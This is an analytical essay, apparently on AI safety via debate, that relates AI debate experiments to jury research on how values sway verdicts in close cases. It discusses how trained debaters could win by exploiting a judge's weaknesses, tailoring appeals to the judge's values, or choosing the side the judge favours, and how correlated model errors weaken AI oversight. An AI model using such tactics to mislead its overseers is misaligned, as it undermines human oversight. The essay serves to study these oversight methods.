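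Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The more persuasive the debater, the more often the judge picked the correct answer. Accuracy also rose when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the arguments.

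The same methods had the opposite effect with consultants. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth but poor at arguing for falsehoods, so they had more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

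Having an opponent probably explains much of the difference between debate and consultancy. If a consultant finds a more convincing way to misread a line in the story, the judge can't look it up. In a debate, an opponent who has improved just as much can expose the misreading by quoting the next line. So persuasiveness helped the judge in a setting where the opponent could check every claim against the story and show the judge verified quotations. On a value-laden question, the most persuasive of 16 arguments may be the one with the best evidence or merely the most moving one.

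In 2024, Kenton and colleagues again found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, even when the judge was a weaker model. They tested a wider range of questions, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and the improvement was smaller than in earlier experiments. Having debaters write several arguments and submit the best one made little difference. Perhaps choosing better evidence helps a debater less when the judge can already see all of it.

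Training debaters on verdicts could make them far more persuasive than choosing between drafts does. In Kenton and colleagues' later training experiment, debaters became more persuasive by making ever longer attacks, but this worked because of a weakness in the judge.

### A simple model of truth and skill

A toy model, offered only as an illustration, helps to show when skill decides a debate. Let *t* be the honest side's truth advantage, and let *s* be its lead in skill, which is negative if the honest debater is weaker. Suppose that the two simply add up to the log-odds of winning, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The honest side then wins with probability

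1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* + *s*))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of *t* or *s* equal to about 174 Elo points.

| Honest debater | Large truth advantage (*t* = 1.5) | Small truth advantage (*t* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled (*s* = 1) | 92% | 77% |
| Equally skilled (*s* = 0) | 82% | 55% |
| Less skilled (*s* = −1) | 62% | 31% |

The honest side usually beats a more skilled debater when the truth advantage is large, but when the advantage is small, the same skill gap makes it lose more than two-thirds of debates.

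When copies of Khan and colleagues' strongest debater argued with each other, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, which correspond to truth advantages (*t*) of about 1.2 and 2.0. On the same scale, the differences between lawyers range from about 0.2, for dismissals in Texas, to about 1.2, for life sentences in Philadelphia, so a skill gap of 1 is large but plausible. Nobody can calculate *t* this way for a value-laden question with no agreed answer, but it may well be small, because the honest side has no decisive passage to quote.

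Now suppose one debater is better by 1 and a coin toss decides who gets the correct answer. If *t* is 1.5, the correct answer wins 77% of the time and the better debater wins 65% of the time, so the verdict depends more on the truth than on skill. If *t* is 0.2, the correct answer wins only 54% of the time and the better debater wins 73% of the time, so the verdict depends mostly on who argues better.

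A more capable judge would not necessarily correct this. Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI judges were more accurate, but that debaters' ratings also differed more under these judges. If a more discerning judge doubles the effect of both truth and skill, a less skilled honest debater's chance of winning rises from 62% to 73% when *t* starts at 1.5, but falls from 31% to 17% when *t* starts at 0.2. Better judgement of arguments helps the honest side only if its arguments are better, and a weaker debater with a small truth advantage may not find better ones.

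### What equal debaters leave unsolved

Using two copies of one model, as Michael and colleagues recommend, should bring *s* close to zero. This keeps the honest side from being outclassed, which no court can guarantee, but it does not change the truth advantage, *t*. In the table, when *t* is 0.2, matching the debaters' skill raises the honest side's probability of winning from 31% to 55%, only slightly better than chance.

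Two copies of a model are not always equally good at arguing for their assigned answers. The models that Khan and colleagues tested had been through RLHF, which tends to make models honest. Such a model may argue weakly for a falsehood, either because its training discourages it from doing so or because it has had little practice. Some of the truth advantage in their experiment could therefore be a difference in skill created by training. If so, it might shrink once developers reward debaters for winning on either side. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

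A model's trained values could also make a debate lopsided, even between two copies with identical abilities. Suppose a developer has trained a model to be cautious about anything that might endanger children. One copy may then argue fluently for a lower speed limit, while the other apologizes so often for defending the current, higher one that it sounds unconvinced.

Even if the debaters are equally able and willing, one answer may be easier to argue for. Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the results, because some answers in their experiment were easier to defend than others. This compares debaters fairly, since both get the easier answer once. The other answer is still harder to defend, though, which remains a problem for anyone who needs a verdict on a particular question.

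The distinction matters because, in the model, judges can be right 62% of the time for different reasons. In one set of debates, every question has a truth advantage of 1.5, but the honest debater is always weaker by 1. In another set, the debaters are equally skilled, but the questions differ. On half of them, the honest side has an advantage of 2.5 and wins 92% of the time. On the other half, the wrong answer is easier to argue for, so the honest side has a disadvantage of 0.8 and wins only 31% of the time. Making the debaters equally skilled would raise accuracy in the first set to 82% but would not change it in the second, where they already are.

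The second set could easily arise if judges share a blind spot, such as trusting a large study without noticing that it is confounded. The side that cites the study will then tend to win, even if the debaters are equally skilled. Making both debaters more skilled might help if the honest one finds a way to explain the confound, but it might also help the dishonest one present the study more persuasively.

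Having debaters swap sides can at least separate their skill from how easy an answer is to defend. If the same debater keeps winning after the swap, skill is probably deciding the result, but if the same answer keeps winning, the cause is probably something about the answer. If there is an answer key, researchers can then check whether that answer tends to be the correct one.

A city council debating its speed limit has no such answer key. A child hit by a car is easier to picture than a few seconds' delay for each of thousands of drivers, so the case for the lower limit might win no matter which copy argues it. The council would then know which case persuades the resident more easily, but it would need a separate reason to think that case is better.

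## How jurors' values fill the gap when evidence is close

Who is judging partly determines which of two answers is easier to defend. A parent may need less persuading than a delivery driver that a street should have a lower speed limit. Trials can be used to study this because the trial judge and the jurors hear the same evidence from the same lawyers. When they would reach different verdicts, the difference probably comes mostly from the views and experience they had before the trial.

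### How often juries and trial judges agree

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to juries, and published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C.

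| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

(Both columns count half of the deadlocked juries as convicting and half as acquitting.)

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most trials end in conviction. If judges and juries had convicted at their actual rates but independently of each other, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time.

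In the later trials, agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. The jurors or trial judges may have differed between cities, but the cases may have differed too, because lawyers decide which cases to settle partly by guessing what a local jury would do.

### The liberation hypothesis

Kalven and Zeisel also asked the trial judges why they thought juries had disagreed with them. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that, after the two researchers weighted the answers, different views of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law for 40%, and unequally matched lawyers for only 4%. The low figure for lawyers doesn't contradict the research on their skill, because a lawyer who persuades both the trial judge and the jury causes no disagreement.

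Trial judges often mentioned the evidence and the jurors' feelings together. From this, Kalven and Zeisel developed the liberation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side, but a close case frees them "from the discipline of the evidence," and their feelings then influence how they resolve their doubts.

Suppose a tenant is on trial for hitting a landlord who was trying to evict a family. Jurors who dislike the landlord will probably still convict if a camera recorded the punch. But if the only evidence is the landlord's word against the tenant's, those jurors may believe the tenant.

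Sympathy can affect verdicts more in close cases even if jurors feel it equally strongly in every case. Suppose the evidence and a juror's sympathy add up to the log-odds of a conviction, just as truth and skill added up to the log-odds of winning in the earlier toy model, and that sympathy is worth 1 in either direction. If the evidence is perfectly balanced, a juror who sympathises with the tenant convicts 27% of the time and one who sympathises with the landlord 73% of the time, a difference of 46 percentage points. If the evidence for conviction is worth 4, the figures are 95% and 99%, a difference of only 4 points. So jurors may be consulting their values all the time, even if researchers can detect the effect only when the evidence is weak.

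A more serious problem is that Kalven and Zeisel relied on trial judges' beliefs about jurors' motives and never asked the jurors themselves. Trial judges are not especially good at predicting juries. In the later trials, judges correctly predicted 81% of verdicts, but only 69% when they expected an acquittal.

### Tests in real trials

In *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* (1986), Reskin and Visher studied 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. They recorded whether the prosecution had hard evidence, such as a weapon or an injury, and whether jurors responded to things that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's looks or comments about the victim's morals. These things influenced jurors mostly when the prosecution had little hard evidence. This fits the hypothesis well, though 38 trials of one kind of crime are a small sample.

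Devine and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2009, but with different influences. According to Farrell and Givelber, the seriousness of the charge, pretrial publicity and the trial's complexity affected verdicts only when the prosecution's evidence was weak or ambiguous. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect, however strong the evidence was. The influences that Devine and colleagues detected were therefore not mainly jurors' sympathies. According to Temple Law School's summary, juries were also more likely to convict when the prosecution presented more kinds of evidence, regardless of how strong that evidence seemed.

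Farrell and Givelber tested the hypothesis more directly. They used 289 of the trials from the same four cities, whose jurors had filled in questionnaires about their sympathy for the defendant, the fairness of the law and the closeness of the case. Juries and trial judges agreed on 91% of the cases that jurors considered clear and 59% of those they considered close. So far, this is what Kalven and Zeisel would have expected.

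But in the cases that jurors considered close, neither their sympathy nor their opinion of the law predicted whether they would acquit someone the trial judge would have convicted. Across all the trials, they reported slightly more sympathy for defendants they convicted. The best predictor of an acquittal the judge disagreed with was a clean criminal record. Juries gave these acquittals in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record and 13.5% of the others. Farrell and Givelber conclude that jurors in close cases evaluate the evidence differently from judges.

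That conclusion may be too strong. The jurors answered after giving their verdict, when they might well have felt sorry for someone they had just convicted and had no reason to worry about someone they had just acquitted. Farrell and Givelber acknowledge that sympathy might also have made the evidence seem close. And jurors could have taken a clean record either as evidence of good character or as a reason to feel sympathetic.

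Another, simpler reason for jurors to acquit in close cases is that the law requires them to. Eisenberg and colleagues asked trial judges to rate the evidence from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong). In cases rated 4, the judges would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Juries seem to demand stronger evidence than judges do. As the calculation about reasonable doubt showed, how much evidence a juror should demand depends on how bad they think it is to convict an innocent person. That is a value, but a juror can hold it without sympathizing with the particular defendant.

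However, jurors' stated standards for reasonable doubt don't fit this explanation. In an older survey by Simon and Mahan, which Eisenberg and colleagues cite, 106 judges put the standard at 89% certainty on average and 25 jurors put it at 79%, so the jurors should have been readier to convict than the judges. Perhaps people can't translate their standard into a percentage, or perhaps jurors find the same evidence less convincing than trial judges do.

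### What people saw in a police chase

People's values might also affect what they think happened. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman studied this in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), using a police video from a real case. In 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris fled. About seven minutes later, an officer deliberately rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. He sued for excessive force. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one without letting the case go to a jury. The majority thought no reasonable juror who had seen the video could believe Harris's account of the chase, and it put the video online so that people could judge for themselves.

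Kahan and colleagues took up the offer by showing the video to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. Participants then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers had used earlier surveys to divide participants into "hierarchs", who are more comfortable with traditional differences in status and authority, and "egalitarians", who are less so.

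Most participants agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the danger justified ramming the car, and 74% blamed Harris more than the police. But the groups' average ratings differed.

| Statement | Egalitarians | Hierarchs | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death. | 4.90 | 5.05 | 4.42 | 5.03 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public. | 3.52 | 2.84 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
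| The danger justified ending the chase in a way that risked Harris's life. | 4.14 | 4.73 | 3.51 | 4.55 |

Kahan and colleagues think people unconsciously form beliefs that suit the groups they belong to. A person who respects authority may readily see a fleeing driver as a menace, while one who distrusts it may be quicker to see the police as reckless.

Their data support this less clearly for facts than for evaluations. Hierarchs and egalitarians hardly differed on whether Harris had endangered the public, which is the most factual statement in the table, and views about hierarchy had no significant effect on that answer when the other characteristics were held constant. Those views did affect whether people thought the chase was worth the danger, but two people could see the same driving and disagree about that. In the speed-limit example, that judgment would be part of the weighing.

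The size of the effect depends on whom one compares. Kahan and colleagues' statistical model predicted that only 24% of people like Ron, an imaginary juror who is a wealthy, very conservative white man from Arizona with hierarchical and individualist views, would say the chase wasn't worth the danger. For people like Linda, an imaginary liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest income and the opposite outlook, it predicted 77%. That difference would matter to a lawyer choosing jurors, but people who combine so many of these characteristics are unusual. Across the whole sample, everything the researchers recorded about participants explained only 4% to 14% of the variation in their answers.

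Values are also hard to separate from experience. Black participants may have had worse encounters with the police, or known people who had, which would give them good reason to doubt an officer's decision. In that case they started with a different prior belief, as the mainstream judges and sceptics did in the COVID-19 debates. There is also no known correct answer for the video, so the researchers could show that people disagreed but not who was wrong.

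### One protest, two causes

A later experiment dealt with both of these problems. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed all participants the same video of a demonstration. They told half that the demonstrators were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were opposing "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the US military. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, participants acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police, who had broken up the demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building.

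People with opposing outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened anyone, even when researchers told them the same thing about the protesters' cause. People with the same outlook also disagreed sharply when they heard about different causes. The second result is better evidence than anything in the police chase experiment because the researchers randomly assigned the cause each person heard about. Personal experience therefore can't explain why one half of a like-minded group saw people blocking a door and the other half didn't.

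This also reveals mistakes even when nobody knows the correct answers. Whether the protesters in the video blocked somebody's way doesn't depend on what they were protesting about, so if the two halves of a group give different answers, some must be wrong. The experiment with identical résumés and different names works in much the same way. The inference is weaker for judgments about threats, since a gesture might reasonably seem more menacing outside a clinic than outside a recruiting office.

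Unsurprisingly, people approve of protests for causes they support. Richardson (2022), in *Standing up or giving up*, reports that liberals rated Black Lives Matter protests as more moral than conservatives did, that the difference disappeared for gun-rights protests, and that it largely reversed for protests in support of the police. Disagreement about whether a protest is right may reflect values that people are entitled to hold. It is more worrying if those values also affect what people see, such as whether somebody is standing in a doorway.

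Professional training may help in some cases. In 2016, Kahan and other colleagues reported an experiment in which 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public interpreted ambiguous laws. Both groups were culturally divided over political issues such as climate change, but only the public's interpretations followed those divisions. However, trained lawyers share methods for interpreting laws, and they don't obviously share one for deciding how dangerous a chase looks. If the same is true of AI debate, training its judges should help most on questions that already have agreed standards.

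### Agreeing about outrage but not about money

Some jury decisions involve almost no factual questions. In US civil cases, for example, a jury may order a defendant who has behaved very badly to pay punitive damages, which are meant as punishment and are added to compensation for the harm. Even when the jurors know exactly what the defendant did, they still have to decide how much punishment it deserves.

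The amounts juries award in punitive damages can seem arbitrary. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW in Alabama, argued in the same court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million and the other nothing.

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to consider personal injury cases and judge how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay. People largely agreed about the outrage and the severity, but their dollar amounts were erratic, so different moral standards did not explain the variation in awards. In a companion article, *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade add that ratings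 on a scale from 0 to 6 were much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender.

The difference lies in the scale. A scale from 0 to 6 has a top, so people can place the worst behaviour they can imagine near 6 and rate other acts against it. Dollars have no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors how many dollars a moderately outrageous act warrants, so each juror has to make up a conversion. Three jurors could give the same ratings to three cases, yet one might value each point at $50,000, another at $500,000 and the third at $5 million.

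| Shared rating | Juror A | Juror B | Juror C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $200,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $300,000 | $3 million | $30 million |

All three jurors rank the cases in the same order and even agree that the worst is three times as bad as the mildest. Yet Juror C would charge the mildest offender 33 times as much as Juror A would charge the worst one. A defendant should worry more about which juror is deciding than about what they did. (Deliberation makes actual awards more erratic, rather than less.)

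The agreement about outrage may not extend to more divisive cases. Most people probably dislike a company that carelessly injures its customers, whatever their politics, but they tend to take sides over a police chase or a protest. Exxon paid for the research while appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the company had an obvious interest in evidence that juries are unpredictable.

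The distinction between ranking and scale is still useful for the speed-limit debate. One resident would accept 5,000 hours of delay to prevent a serious injury, and another would accept 100,000. These figures may exaggerate how much their values differ, because hours of delay are another scale with no upper limit and no standard conversion to injuries. The two residents might rank ten road safety schemes in exactly the same order. If so, asking them to compare schemes would show how far they disagree better than asking for a number.

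### What to expect when the judge of an AI debate has values

These findings suggest that the verdict in an AI debate would depend on the judge's outlook when the evidence is close or the question is about values. Researchers could test this by measuring judges' values first, then showing them all the same debate and varying the strength of the evidence. If so, judges with different values would disagree most when the evidence is most evenly balanced. The effect could be larger than in a criminal trial, because a debate judge has no burden of proof to settle close cases. But it could be fairly small on many questions, since three-quarters of the people who watched the police chase agreed about the ramming despite their different values.

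A judge's reliance on values would be a failure if those values affected what the judge believed about the facts as well as how the judge weighed the considerations on each side. For example, a resident who dislikes speed limits might decide that the injury figures are wrong. A single overall verdict wouldn't show this, so experimenters would need to ask about the facts separately.

Debaters should also gain by appealing to the judge's values. Suppose Alice argues that the officer was right to ram Harris's car, and Bob argues that he was wrong. Alice might tell a judge like Ron what happens when drivers learn that they can ignore the police. Bob might ask a judge like Linda how a speeding offence ended with a man paralysed. Neither has to say anything false, and Bob can't quote a passage to show that Ron cares too much about obedience.

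In the toy model, if the evidence is balanced and an appeal that suits the judge is worth 1, a debater who makes it wins 73% of the time against an opponent who makes none. If the appeal suits only 60% of judges and puts off the rest by the same amount, the debater wins about 55% of the time. A debater would therefore benefit from knowing what the judge is like. In protocols where judges ask questions between rounds, those questions may reveal the judges' outlook. The debaters wouldn't need any theory of politics to use this, because training rewards whatever wins.

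Both debaters can appeal to the judges' values, and these appeals may partly cancel out. But this will sometimes be easier for one debater than the other. If nearly all the judges are like Ron, Alice's answer fits their values more easily than Bob's, whichever debater defends it.

The protest experiment suggests one reply for an honest debater. If the judge says the protesters were blocking the door, the debater could ask whether the judge would say the same about protesters for the opposite cause standing in the same place. This might help the judge notice the inconsistency. But Kahan and colleagues warn in the police chase study that people readily see this kind of bias in others and rarely in themselves, so the judge may answer yes.

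## What happens when AI systems debate moral and opinion questions

A debater who knows a judge's values can adapt its arguments to them and, if the rules let it choose a side, pick the one the judge already likes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave AI models that choice on moral and opinion questions with no agreed answer. They also recorded which side each model believed in, something earlier experimenters had mostly ignored. This matters because a debater assigned a wrong answer isn't lying if it thinks the answer is right, and it may then argue just as well as its opponent.

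### Finding out what a model believes

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. They took 200 from MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios that each offer two possible actions, and 50 from dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. The other 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and counted a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded each question, asked it again, and dropped it if any model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

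This procedure measures consistency, which is not quite the same as belief. The instructions also told the models not to be neutral, so a model with no real preference still had to pick a side. Carro and colleagues themselves call the method relatively weak. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that some models' moral preferences depend on whether the researcher asks about one option or offers several. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models judged dilemmas differently after discussing them in pairs, so a belief measured before a conversation may change during it.

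Dropping the inconsistent answers probably left a larger share of easy questions. The remaining questions include whether a trial judge should accept a large bribe and whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Some are harder, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a difficult time and needs to pass. MoralChoice deliberately includes one-sided cases. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the same collection, gives the example of a lifeguard who can rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them.

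### Choosing the judge's side

For each question, Carro and colleagues described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. When a model had put duty above revenge, for instance, they described a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They then asked the model which side it wanted to defend to this judge. The models often chose the side the judge would favour over the one they believed, which they rarely did when they knew nothing about the judge.

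Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but they had told the models that the goal was to convince the judge, and picking the easier side is a sensible way to do that. The result doesn't show that the models would mislead someone who asked for their honest opinion. This behavior is more of a problem for the original debate proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters know what the judge thinks, both may choose the judge's answer, and the judge won't hear the case against it.

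A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then judged the debates. It was instructed to be objective and did not play the vindictive person or any of the other characters. Nobody measured Haiku's own opinions. The debaters were still instructed to convince the character.

In one set of debates, both sides wrote each turn at the same time. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and Haiku read each debate twice, once with each side's arguments first. The strongest debater, o3, won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, as were consultants.

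Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare pairs of individual arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The models won more often when arguing for their beliefs, even though GPT-5 tended to rate those arguments as worse.

### Whether this shows that lying is harder

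Carro and colleagues take the higher win rate as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They explain the quality ratings by noting that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

But the theory relies on an opponent exposing a false step, and these debaters did not have to lie. A model that thinks the teacher should report the cheating student can argue insincerely for mercy without saying anything its opponent could expose as false.

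The models' beliefs were also not random. They presumably oppose taking bribes for much the same reasons that make the case against bribery easy to argue. Swapping sides therefore doesn't separate the effect of believing a position from the effect of having the easier one to argue.

The descriptions of the judge may also have distorted the results. When the judge is described as vindictive, a model defending revenge may write something that puts off an objective judge, while a model defending its own belief may argue more carefully because the judge it was given would be hostile to that belief.

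### A judge who agrees with the debaters

Haiku, the judge, may have shared the debaters' opinions. If so, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for Haiku's, and would win more often even if sincerity made no difference.

Haiku's verdicts were certainly consistent. The table compares how often it chose its more frequent answer to a question with what a judge tossing a coin would manage. (Even a coin rarely splits exactly evenly.)

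| Format | Verdicts per question | Haiku | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, simultaneous | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The simultaneous debates are the most informative, because every model defended both answers. A judge that based its verdicts only on which model argued better would have chosen each answer equally often. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. One side may also have had much better arguments, as it surely did on the bribe question. Asking Haiku the questions without a debate would have helped distinguish these explanations.

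Other research makes it plausible that models share opinions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which introduced MoralChoice, surveyed 28 models. Most gave commonsense answers in clear cases and uncertain answers in ambiguous ones, but answers from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models agreed strongly even in some ambiguous cases. *From Stability to Inconsistency* found that newer models also had very similar moral profiles, usually putting care and fairness first and rarely choosing loyalty or sanctity.

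*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because they had most divided commenters. Even so, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently gave the same verdict, out of five possible ones, 66% of the time. Much of this agreement came from a shared tendency to clear the person asking. GPT-4.1 did so in 79% of cases and Claude in 56%, so both would have done so about 44% of the time even if their answers were unrelated. The models differed in some of the values they cited, with GPT-4.1 appealing more to personal autonomy and Claude to constructive dialogue.

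The toy model shows how much shared opinions could matter. Suppose that believing one's own argument is worth nothing, that having the judge's agreement is worth 1, and that the judge shares the debaters' opinion on 90% of questions. A debater defending its own belief then wins

0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27% ≈ 68%

of the time against an opponent with the same belief who has to argue the other side.

Shared opinions would also explain why better arguments lost, since a judge may reject a good argument if it disagrees with the conclusion. I would not rely heavily on the quality ratings, though, because GPT-5 rated the arguments outside their debates, and de Wynter and Yuan found in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that models can argue persuasively without showing that they understand argument quality.

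Researchers can detect mistakes that AI models share on factual questions by checking their answers against an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that AI judges mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. Moral questions have no answer key that would reveal a blind spot shared by the debaters and the judge.

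### Taking sides when people disagree

Haiku had to choose one of two answers, but in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) let models decline to choose. The researchers assembled about 900 questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people agreed on the answer. Five models answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. Each model also judged both pairs of opposing answers and debates between two copies of itself, and could declare a tie.

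The models gave neutral responses much less often as judges than when they answered directly. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Kind of question | Example | Judging two answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | Are there parallel universes? | −88 | −56 |
| Controversial | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | −87 | −60 |
| Matter of taste | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | −83 | −40 |
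| Moral dilemma | Should doctors paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis? | −52 | −42 |

The first row matters most for underdetermined questions. Nobody knows whether there are parallel universes, so "debatable" is arguably the correct answer, and most of the models could give it when asked directly. Debate still produced many verdicts that the evidence could not justify, though fewer than a simple comparison of two answers did, perhaps because each side faced objections.

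A judge may name the side that argued better without thinking the question is settled. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. Debate training would reward the winner whether or not the judge thinks the question is settled, so the winner would learn to sound certain about unsettled questions, such as whether parallel universes exist. Neutrality also isn't always the right goal. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want a model to take a position on some divisive questions.

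The number of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment, declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model was debating. Llama 3.1 8B declared them in 62% to 65%. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges stick to their initial stance. The tie counts don't fully support this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties while changing its mind about who should win the other debates.

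Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, likewise had two copies of a model try to persuade a third, neutral copy, to test how firmly the model held its opinions. The method is good for that purpose but poor for finding out whether debate corrects those opinions, because all three copies had the same training.

### Speaking first or last

When debaters take turns, the second speaker makes the final argument, which the first speaker has no chance to answer. In Carro and colleagues' turn-taking debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. The pattern was more extreme in an earlier experiment, *Debatrix* (2024), where GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always chose one of the last two to speak, usually the last.

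However, the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' debates may have had another advantage. The first speaker chose its side, often abandoning its own belief to suit the described judge, and left the other side to the second speaker. If the models mostly shared opinions, the second speaker often received the side that both debaters and the real judge, Haiku, preferred. For example, if the first speaker gave up the shared opinion on 60% of questions and Haiku voted for that opinion 85% of the time, the second speaker would win 57% of debates even if speaking order had no effect.

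Judges may favour the first speaker. In the detective-story experiment of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each always with the same speaking order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may just have been easier.

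Order also matters when models discuss a question without a separate judge.

- In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model had more influence on two weaker ones when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group's answers were more accurate.
- In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models discussing abortion, climate change and gun violence initially leaned towards whichever party's representative spoke first. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly gone.
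- Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in only 3% of disputes. It looked stubborn in one format and compliant in the other.

These results don't support a general rule about which place in the order is better. Simultaneous turns give both debaters the same chances to reply, but the judge still has to read one argument first, and Khan and colleagues found that reading order affects AI judges too. On a moral question, an experimenter can detect this effect only by repeating the debate in the opposite order and seeing whether the verdict changes.

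### What experiments with people add

Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment had no human judges and could not measure accuracy, as they acknowledge. Some later experiments involved people, but none fully addresses both limitations.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, staged 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence and convincingness. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, perhaps because the better case persuaded them, or perhaps because they gave the win to the side they were coming to like. The study did not test debates between two equally capable AI systems.

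de Wynter and Yuan also studied debates between people and models, and found that the models could change the minds of both participants and audiences. People who knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI system were more critical of its arguments.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studies conversations with a single model that has been given a moral outlook, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate. Its two preregistered studies examine whether changes in people's moral inclinations last and whether they extend to real policies. Debate experiments could also check people's views again later, because someone who agrees with a debater on the day may be going along with it without having changed their mind.

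### Separating truth from agreement with the judge

To find out why debaters win more often when they argue for their own beliefs, experimenters need debaters and judges who disagree with each other. The table shows how often a debater would win in the toy model if only one factor mattered and was worth 1.

| Debater's view of its side | Judge's view of that side | Only the debater's belief matters | Only the judge's agreement matters |
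|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 73% | 73% |
| Against | Against | 27% | 27% |
| For | Against | 73% | 27% |
| Against | For | 27% | 73% |

Models with similar opinions mostly produce cases in the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same results. Only cases in the last two rows can distinguish between the two explanations.

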